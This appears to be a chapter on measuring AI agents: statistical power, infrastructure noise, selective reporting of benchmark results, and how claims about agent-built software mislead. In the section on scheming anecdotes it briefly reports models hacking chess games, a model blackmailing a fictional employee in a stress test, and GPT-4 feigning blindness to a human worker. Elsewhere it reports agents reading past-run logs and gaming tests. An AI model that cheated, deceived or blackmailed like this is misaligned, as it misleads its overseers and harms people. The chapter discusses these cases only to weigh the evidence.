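The calculation is the same as for days in one run of a shop. If 100 tasks come in ten groups of ten, and the scores within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 tasks give only as much information as about 27 independent ones. The standard error for one run per task rises from 5.0 points to 9.6. Miller recommends correcting for this with the clustered standard error, which uses the variation between groups instead of treating every task as separate. An evaluator can combine it with pairing by calculating the difference between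 two agents on each task and checking how much those differences vary from group to group. But the correction is unreliable when there are only a few groups, and it isn't necessary if the claim is only about the tasks in the benchmark.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

A study's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. Before testing two agents, an evaluator can calculate how many repeats of the benchmark are needed to reach that power.

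Suppose two agents' scores vary from one repeat of a benchmark to the next with the same standard deviation, σ. If each agent repeats the benchmark n times, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator reports a difference only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would exceed the threshold only half the time. On a bell curve, 80% of results are above a point 0.84 standard errors below the average. To reach 80% power, the true difference, Δ, therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

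Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

or about 15.7 × σ²/Δ². The median standard deviation in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points. The table gives the repeats each agent needs at that value and at the lowest and highest values they observed.

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
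| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a two-point difference between agents usually takes nine repeats per agent, or 4,500 runs each on SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many, which is 36 repeats or 18,000 runs each. Raising the power from 80% to 95% for a two-point difference takes 15 repeats instead of nine.

The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula assumes that the evaluator knows σ. One repeat gives no information about how much an agent's scores vary, and two give very little. An evaluator can estimate σ from earlier tests of a similar agent if the two agents have similar success rates, because the scores of an agent that completes nearly every task can vary less.

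With only one repeat per agent and σ at 1.5 points, a measured lead must be at least 4.2 points to reach the 5% standard. A true difference of two points would reach it only about 15% of the time, and would then appear more than twice its real size. Two repeats of the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from one repeat. Some of those improvements are surely real, but we can't tell which from the published scores.

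This formula doesn't need an adjustment for pairing. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same 500 tasks every time, so their standard deviation already excludes differences in difficulty. For the same reason, nine or 36 repeats support a claim only about those 500 tasks. If two agents' strengths differed as much as in the paired example above, the estimated gap between them on similar tasks in general would still have a standard error of 1.1 points after unlimited repeats of 500 tasks, so a one-point lead could never be convincing evidence that one agent is better at such tasks. More repeats also don't correct errors caused by faulty tests.

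### Small leads in published comparisons

Few researchers run enough repeats to detect the improvements they report. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 comparisons from nine papers that introduced methods for improving an agent automatically. These methods rewrite the agent's instructions, notes or scaffold and keep the versions that score higher. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads were between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the comparisons included an estimate of how much the scores varied, and only six used scores averaged over more than one attempt at improving the agent.

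Zeng and colleagues then measured that variation themselves, using seven methods, six models and more than 2.1 million test runs. By chance, a method may produce a better agent on one attempt than on another, and the same agent may score differently when it repeats the test. The table shows how many times each method would have to produce and test a new agent to detect a given lead with 80% power.

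| Benchmark | Test tasks | 1.2-point lead | 3.4-point lead | 6.6-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 281 | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 148 | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 67 | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 53 | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Benchmarks with fewer tasks need more repeats. Detecting the 3.4-point lead takes about 1,200 to 1,500 runs on every benchmark, counting runs as the number of test tasks times the number of repeats. This is close to what the formulas in this section predict when the variance per task is 0.10. As a rule of thumb, detecting a lead of three or four points takes well over a thousand runs for each agent, whether they come from a few repeats of a large benchmark or many repeats of a small one.

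For comparison, detecting a 3.4-point lead on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would take about four repeats at the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, because someone comparing two finished agents doesn't have to allow for luck in how a method produced them.

Separating the two kinds of luck can save money. Producing an improved agent for Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens. Most of the noise on that benchmark comes from testing, so if evaluators tested each agent many times, they would need to produce only about three agents per method, instead of 23, to detect the 3.4-point lead. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, they would need about nine instead of 19, because the agents differ more in quality.

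Zeng and colleagues also estimated how often a table with one result per method would rank the best method first. With four methods to choose from, it did so 73% of the time on ALFWorld but only 33% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess.

### When the computer changes the score

Even with enough repeats, two scores may differ because of the computers that ran the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents do technical work by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends how much of each to give every task, but evaluators enforce these limits differently. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the system behind the official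 leaderboard allowed brief excesses.

Anthropic ran the same agent, with the same Claude model, on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of limits to no limit. The score was six points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. By the formula for repeats, six points is three times the smallest difference that nine repeats of SWE-bench Verified can reliably detect.

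Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount cut failures caused by the test system from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely moved, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased the score by almost four points, while such failures fell by only 1.6 points. Anthropic had in effect made the test easier, because the agent could now use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that needed a lot of memory.

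Running both agents on identical computers removes one unfair advantage, but the resource limit can still favour one of them. In a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some language models begin by installing a standard set of data analysis packages. Under a strict limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models code the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit. Strict limits favour economical agents, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of resources. An evaluator should therefore choose the limit that best matches how people will use the agents, and publish it.

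The evidence that memory alone changes scores is weaker. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs each, Anthropic found that the score rose steadily with more memory and was 1.54 points higher with five times the original amount. Anthropic doesn't report a p-value for this increase. If the within-task variance was about 0.11, as it was for DeepSWE, the standard error of the difference would be about one point, so chance could account for much of the increase. The increase is in the same direction as the larger effect on Terminal-Bench, where tasks use more memory.

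Anthropic's engineers have also noticed that scores change with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model is slower when it is busy, although they have not measured this formally. They suggest spreading runs over several times and days, and doubting any lead below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. Repeating a benchmark 36 times on one computer would not correct for differences between set-ups. If each developer tests its own agent on its own equipment, even a precisely measured one-point lead might be due to either a better agent or a computer with more memory.

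## Choosing which attempts and scores to report

A company can publish a true result that misleads because it was picked from many others. The intervals and tests in the last two sections assume that evaluators count every run. Selective reporting breaks that assumption, and readers usually can't tell when it has happened.

### One success from many attempts

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a profit in a month of running a simulated shop. A company runs the simulation 20 times and publishes a video of one profitable run. The chance that all 20 runs fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the agent's pass@20, its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, is about 88%. Viewers who don't know about the other runs will probably think the video shows a typical one.

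Comparing this agent, which succeeds 10% of the time, with one that succeeds 80% of the time shows how much evidence is lost when attempts are hidden. If the company announces a single run in advance, the 80% agent is eight times as likely to succeed as the 10% agent. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. A reader who initially thought the two agents equally likely should, after seeing a success, be about 89% sure that the company has the better one.

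If the company made 20 attempts and would have published any success, the 80% agent was almost certain to succeed at least once, and the 10% agent had an 88% chance of doing so. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.14, so the same reader should raise their probability that the company has the 80% agent only from 50% to 53%.

| Attempts made | 10% agent succeeds at least once | 80% agent succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
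|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 1.14 |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 1.01 |

The video could look the same in every row, and readers seldom know which row applies. If they think the company is equally likely to have made one attempt or 20, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so the suspicion of hidden retries alone removes most of the evidence. A company that succeeded on its only attempt therefore has a good reason to announce its runs in advance.

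Disclosing the failures makes the report informative again, though it may then favor the 10% agent. Two failures followed by a success are about 2.5 times as likely from the 10% agent as from the 80% agent. One success in 20 attempts all but rules out the 80% agent.

Selection can also happen without anyone hiding anything. If 100 people each try an agent once on a task where it has a 1% success rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it succeed. That person posts the result online, and the others have nothing interesting to post. The post is accurate and its writer made only one attempt, but its readers see the best of 100 attempts.

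### Sixty-eight open mathematics problems

AI companies and hobbyists have announced many solutions to open mathematics problems, usually without saying how many problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call these solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that people announce their successes but not their failures.

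Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows how many problems the models attempted as well as how many they solved. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Of the five models they tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four solved none.

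Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works, made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
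| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports both counts separately. Astra's score on the benchmark remains 3%, and another table lists the additional attempts with a warning that they don't count towards it. Readers can therefore see the selection and allow for it. They can use the count of five to judge whether Astra can ever solve such problems, and the count of two to estimate what one $300 attempt is likely to achieve.

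Reporting only the cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems would have made the results look much more impressive. Those attempts cost less than $1,600 in total, or about $320 per problem, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about another set of results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He calls them fantastic for $2,000, but says the price should also account for any failed attempts.

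Epoch AI also left a success out of the score. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, when Epoch AI was using an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. At the actual prices, the solution had cost $405, which was over budget, so it didn't count. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Adamczewski and Bloom think it was probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. An evaluator who set the budget after seeing the results could easily have found a reason to set it at $500 and count the solution.

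Even with every attempt disclosed, the larger set doesn't give a reliable success rate. Fourteen of the 192 attempts in the table (7%) succeeded, but ten of those successes came from two problems that Astra solved every time. Epoch AI could have raised the percentage by running Astra on those two again. Three failures on a problem also don't show that Astra can't solve it. If it had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

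*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI systems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page labels each solution as part of a benchmark run, another attempt by Epoch AI, or work from outside the organization. The 17 include solutions by anyone, at any cost, so comparing them with Astra's two doesn't show how much a model improved under the $300 limit. Without the labels, a reader might make that comparison and conclude that AI had become eight times better at mathematics in two months.

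### The best of ten scores

Choosing the highest score has a similar effect to choosing a successful run. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the agent's true average. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for SWE-bench Verified, that comes to 2.3 points.

| Runs to choose from | Average excess of the best score |
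|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

The actual repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues fit this calculation well. In the six combinations of model, scaffold and temperature shown in the previous section, the best of ten scores was 1.5 to 2.9 points above the average, with a mean difference of 2.3 points.

Suppose two developers have equally good agents. One runs the benchmark ten times and reports the best score, and the other runs it once and reports that score. All 11 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the first developer will report the higher score ten times out of 11. Even if its agent were two points worse, its reported score would still be slightly higher on average.

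A developer who tests ten different versions of an agent is in a better position, because some of them may really be better. Suppose the versions' true averages and the luck in testing each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The version with the highest score will score about 3.3 points above the average version, but only half of that lead will be real, so on a second test it should lead by about 1.6 points.

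Choosing that version is still sensible, since it is the developer's best guess at which agent is best. The mistake is publishing the score used to choose it. A new test of that version would remove the bias, as long as the developer published the result whatever it was.

### Private variants on a chat leaderboard

People have long argued about this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chat models rather than agents. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings much like those of chess players, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

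*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested several private variants of a model on the Arena before a public release. It identified 27 variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. A developer could see each variant's results and keep the poor ones private. The leaderboard would show one rating for the released model, but not how many variants the developer had tested.

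How much this helped Meta is unknown, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final ratings. They simulated the effect instead, but their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the LMArena team objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how widely the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The team estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

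A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for variants that are equally good. If votes between evenly matched models are like coin tosses, 3,000 votes give a rating with a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 such variants would then be about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's estimate. If the variants differed in quality, the gain could be much larger, but part of it would reflect a better model.

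Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that they were the same. One received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, since each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But a developer who can choose between the copies will publish the one rated 1069 and rank four places higher because of that noise.

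LMArena argues more convincingly that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and that these votes are free of the selection bias. The bias does shrink, but only as the old votes become a smaller share of the total. If a model has 2,000 votes from private testing and another 2,000 from after its release, and all of them count equally, half of the gain it got from luck remains, and the press may already have reported its rank by then.

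After the criticism, LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. That would help readers, but a developer could avoid the label by testing exactly ten. By the same rough calculation, the highest rating among ten equally good variants would be about 12 points too high after 2,000 votes.

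The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says that it published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. But even if readers know that the rules allow private tests, they can't tell from the rules whether a particular rating is the best of two or the best of 27.

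### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator can publish every run and still bias the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. The evaluator runs it once and stops if it succeeds, but otherwise runs it once more and reports both runs.

Out of every four such studies, on average, two will report one success in one run, one will report one success in two runs, and one will report no successes in two runs. The average of the four reported success rates is 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Readers can correct this by adding up the runs instead of averaging the percentages, which gives three successes in six runs, or 50%. Averaging the percentages overstates the rate because evaluators made a second run only when the first failed, and the average gives the one-run studies as much weight as the two-run studies.

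Stopping early also makes it easier to find differences that don't exist. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents by running a benchmark once with each and testing whether the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it isn't, the evaluator adds another repeat for each agent and tests again. The chance of finding a false difference is 5% with a single test, about 14% with up to five tests and about 19% with up to ten. If the evaluator keeps going until a difference is significant, a false one is certain to appear eventually.

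Optional stopping, as statisticians call this, is less of a problem for Bayesian methods. If the evaluator reports every run, the reason for stopping doesn't change how strongly the results favour one success rate over another. Three successes in ten runs give the same Bayesian interval whether the evaluator planned ten runs or stopped at the third success. The p-values and confidence intervals would differ between the two plans. Some statisticians see this as a good reason to prefer Bayesian methods. But no method can correct for runs that the evaluator leaves out without saying so.

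Publishing only results that pass a threshold creates another bias, even when each evaluator runs one planned test. Suppose one agent is truly two points better than another, scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and evaluators publish a lead only if it is statistically significant. The table shows what readers would see.

| Repeats per agent | Chance that the true two-point lead passes | Average lead among results that pass |
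|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5.3 points |
| 4 | 47% | 2.9 points |
| 9 | 81% | 2.2 points |

Lucky results pass the filter much more often than typical ones, so a reader who averages published leads from single repeats will get a figure that is far too high, even though the evaluators have done nothing dishonest and the better agent really is better. With nine repeats, a typical result passes too, which nearly removes the problem.

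The same thing happens if a company announces a new agent only when its score beats the old agent's by a large margin. The new agent will usually score a little lower on its next test, and people may wrongly conclude that it has got worse.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Choosing which score to report can mean choosing between test harnesses, as well as between lucky and unlucky runs. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one test harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and it scores better if it needs fewer moves.

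ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The model gets the same minimal interface as the other models and must select which notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

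| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline figure is the best of six scores, but reporting the best one makes little difference for the adapter, whose scores average 98.3%. The harness matters far more, since the adapter's worst score is 34 points above the Standard harness's best. Repeating the tests would be very unlikely to close that gap. Both headline figures are probably accurate for the system that ARC Prize tested.

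The choice of figure still affected what readers learned. OpenAI's launch post opens by citing 99.9% as evidence that Astra had reached the top of the benchmark, but does not name the harness there. The post also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Both figures come from the adapter.

News reports differed in which score they put first. Willison led with 99.9%, then gave 62.7% and explained the difference. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the lower figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7%,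 which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher figure. In July, before Astra's launch, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had understated what Sol could do. The two settings retain reasoning and condense conversations, and TNW notes that any developer can use them through OpenAI's documented service. A customer who plans to use them should care more about 99.9%, while someone comparing models from several companies needs scores from the same harness. If OpenAI is right, 7.8% is also an even worse comparison for 99.9%, since Sol would have scored higher with the same features.

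ARC Prize published all 12 scores and their costs, so others could easily check OpenAI's choice of one figure for its opening, and several did within a day or so. Readers who saw only that opening could not tell that a second figure existed. Publishing full results elsewhere helps journalists and researchers much more than it helps people who read only a headline.

Other figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered results, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A draft sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter's result at maximum effort, but the published post used the 99.9% from a lower effort setting.

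Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described the practice as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. That would combine optional stopping with choosing the best score. But Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, as developers settle on a version of the model and a way of grading it. Two of the changes also raised scores for models from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Readers would need a list of the runs behind each score to tell whether OpenAI had corrected a mistake or kept rerunning tests to get a better score, because the archived copies show only that the scores changed.

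### Selecting failures

Selective reporting can also make an agent look worse than it is, because people share funny mistakes more readily than routine successes. For example, accounts of Andon Café include the order of eggs that nobody could cook, but few people would write about a sensible order of milk.

Suppose a shop agent makes 50 decisions a day, and 1% of them are absurd. In a 30-day month it will make about 15 absurd decisions, so a visiting reporter will almost certainly have one to write about. A more careful agent, with a tenth of that error rate, will average 1.5 absurd decisions a month and has a 78% chance of making at least one. A news story about a single absurd order is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to come from the careless agent as from the careful one. The story is nearly useless for telling the two agents apart, as is the best of 20 hidden attempts.

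One story can alert a designer to a mistake, but the designer needs both the total number of orders and the number of absurd ones to find out how often the mistake happens. Readers cannot get a fair picture by balancing a company's best videos against the newspapers' worst stories, because neither shows what happens in an ordinary week.

This problem is more serious in research on AI "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers in this field often rely on anecdotes, and compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

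In the best-known example, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase for a new animal. The researchers recorded the signs that impressed them most and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. An ape that makes thousands of signs will sometimes combine two in a way that seems clever. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that much of Nim's signing was repeated requests for food and play.

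Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often the behaviour in each striking example occurred, and in what circumstances. They discuss a study of AI models playing chess, which reported that two models "often" cheated by hacking the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in only 8%, but a reader shown one such game from each could have thought them equally dishonest.

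The choice of scenario can also hide retries. Summerfield and colleagues criticise an Anthropic experiment, in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee, for putting the model under strong pressure and closing off other ways to reach its goal. If researchers rewrite a scenario until a model misbehaves, the final version has been selected from many attempts, even if they then run it a thousand times and report every result. Those runs measure how often the model misbehaves in that scenario, but not how unusual the scenario is.

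A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies published a reply accepting much of this criticism. He agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need repeatable measurements and control conditions, but he defended single examples as proof that a behaviour can occur. He also argued that controls matter less when testers are trying to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules, and said that Anthropic had openly described the blackmail scenario as a stress test.

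Summerfield and colleagues also accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases. They compare a single incident to a tennis player wrongly calling an opponent's serve out, since one bad call isn't enough to tell whether the player is a cheat or made an honest mistake. That is a good objection to inferring a model's general tendencies from one log, but one log can still show that the model acted wrongly on that occasion.

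An anecdote needs a complete account of the run, even if it is only meant to prove that something can happen. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, because the model couldn't. The prompts and the full transcript aren't public, so readers can't check whether someone also hinted that the model should lie.

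## How setup, human help and wording change the impression

Retellings of the TaskRabbit story often leave out the researcher's help, and many accounts of what agents have built also leave out people's work. A typical claim is that an agent built an impressive piece of software from one prompt for a certain number of dollars. Even when the figures are correct, readers may overestimate the agent if they don't know what people prepared before the run, how they helped during it, or what "built" means.

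### Google's operating system

On 19 May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. The agents used the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and worked in Antigravity 2.0, Google's app for directing agents. According to Google, the project took 93 subagents, which each do part of a job for another agent, and would have cost a customer $916.92. The finished system could run the game Doom. Google stressed that the system came "from a single prompt". In an announcement on X, quoted in MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), it said the work took 12 hours and twice used the words "from scratch".

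Later in its post, Google concedes that its approach took more than a couple of lines of prompts and "ended up being many thousands of lines". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, who responded the same week, read this as the length of the single prompt and call Google's claim misleading. But the remark comes from a passage about how Google organised the agents, so it may mean that someone typed a short request to agents that already had thousands of lines of instructions. Google released neither the request nor the instructions. Pradhan (2026), in *93 Agents. 2.6 Billion Tokens. One Working OS*, nevertheless gives the prompt as a single seven-word sentence, which closely matches the wording of Google's announcement on X.

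On either reading, Google had prepared a lot before the run began, including setting up seven kinds of agent. One divided up the work and never wrote code. Others planned, wrote, reviewed and tried to break the code, and an "auditor" looked for cheating, such as code that faked a test result. The scaffold also replaced agents that had stalled. Google says that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, couldn't do the task, which suggests that the model mattered too. But Google doesn't say whether the earlier model had the same scaffold or as many attempts.

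Google presents this scaffold as a product feature. Subscribers to its $200-a-month plan can start the same team of agents with one command, so a single prompt may be enough for them. Rabanser and colleagues ask whether Google tuned the scaffold to this one task. Google says its agents also built a photo editor, a messaging app and a small version of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. That is some evidence against tuning, though Google doesn't report how many attempts those projects took or whether others failed.

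The operating system in the announcement came from a repeat run. The agents had produced their first complete system suspiciously quickly, and Google found that they had been reading conversations from past runs that nobody had cleared. It added safeguards against cheating and started again. To its credit, Google disclosed this, but it doesn't give the number of past runs. Clearing the old conversations stops agents from copying earlier answers, but the engineers still remember what went wrong and can improve the instructions.

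Google writes that the final run had "no additional guidance or corrections from a human". Rabanser and colleagues object that Google never defines human intervention. Someone who restarts a frozen agent or approves a command may not think of that as guidance. Google also doesn't say whether any agent asked a person for help or whether anyone fixed something by hand. For the AlphaZero project, it claims only "minimal human input", so people apparently gave some help.

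The agents may also have had help from existing code. Google points out that simple operating systems are a common project for computer science students, with many public versions, and asks whether the agents merely reproduced them. It cites the AlphaZero project in reply, but AlphaZero has public reimplementations too. Rabanser and colleagues note that Google doesn't report comparing the agents' code with existing code or searching the run logs for copying. Even an agent that copied nothing might find the task fairly easy, because its model had learned from such code in training.

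Outsiders can't investigate any of this because Google published a short video but no prompt, code or logs. It did publish the token count and the price, and Rabanser and colleagues credit it for this because many similar projects disclose no cost. Google also listed features the system lacks, including support for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for most calculations with fractions, and sandboxing, which keeps programs from interfering with each other.

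Despite their criticisms, Rabanser and colleagues think the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help, "without getting stuck or confused". A reader objected in the comments that if Google published too little for anyone to evaluate its claims, and nobody knows how much work led up to the final run, then nobody knows how often the agents got stuck.

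The reader is right about "stuck". Google built a mechanism that checks for stalled agents and replaces them, so some presumably stalled. If Google's account is truthful, it still supports a more cautious conclusion, that the whole team, with its automatic restarts, kept making progress for 12 hours. Rabanser and colleagues also speak of "mounting" evidence, and some of the other evidence comes from projects whose code anyone can inspect.

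### Three projects with public code

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) described how hundreds of agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had written a web browser called FastRender. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) reported that 16 agents at Anthropic had written a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (Faulkner, February 2026) introduced vinext, a substitute for the popular website framework Next.js. Faulkner works at Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites.

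| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Cloudflare's vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A browser "from scratch" in close to a week | A compiler "from scratch" that can build Linux | Next.js rebuilt "from scratch" in under a week |
| Model fees | No dollar figure in Lin's post | Just under $20,000 | About $1,100 |
| Existing material | Web standards; libraries for graphics, text and page layout | Compiler test suites; GCC, an established compiler, as a reference | Vite, an established build tool; tests from Next.js |
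| People's work | Designed the team of agents and its prompts | Designed the tests and improved them as the agents made mistakes | Planned the architecture and regularly corrected the AI |
| Limits the developers disclosed | JavaScript not yet working; never meant for production | Needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on some processors | Experimental; covers 94% of the Next.js interface |

The developers were fairly open about these limits, though some of the browser's limits came out only in a later interview. Most of the exaggeration came from headlines and later retellings.

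### Working software and passing tests

Developers often say software works when it passes the tests they chose. Faulkner reported more than 2,000 automated tests for vinext, some taken directly from Next.js, and called it a "drop-in replacement". Within days, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, had found seven security flaws, two of them critical, according to its chief executive (rauchg on X). PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security firm Hacktron found 24. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a critical flaw that let people get past a login check.

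The tests missed these flaws because they mostly check what ordinary users do. An attacker might send a web address with an extra slash that two parts of the software interpret differently. PentesterLab argues that older programs handle such oddities safely because their developers spent years repairing the damage, and that no specification records everything they learned. Hacktron's *vinext* attributes the flaws to the model's objective, which is to pass the tests by any route that works.

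Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and the other critics were advertising their own security tools, so they all had a reason to look hard for flaws. That doesn't make the flaws harmless, but it is less clear how much AI is to blame for them. To find out, someone would have to audit a week-old framework written by people, using the same tools and searching just as hard.

Faulkner had warned that vinext was experimental and untested under heavy traffic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* complains that Cloudflare buried this warning in the middle of the announcement, which opens by saying that customers already use vinext in production. By April, Cloudflare's *Introducing EmDash* (2026) mentioned the project only in passing, saying that the company had "rebuilt Next.js in one week".

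The result of testing the browser depended on the day. Two days after Lin's post, embedding-shapes tried to build it from the public code and got 34 errors, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). None of the latest 100 saved versions built cleanly either, and there were no instructions. embedding-shapes acknowledged that Lin never claimed in the post that the browser works, but argued that the screenshots and the talk of "meaningful progress" implied it.

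Cursor soon added instructions, and three days later Willison had the browser running on his own computer, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). It displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, with some unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. He was impressed, and thought the obvious faults showed that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

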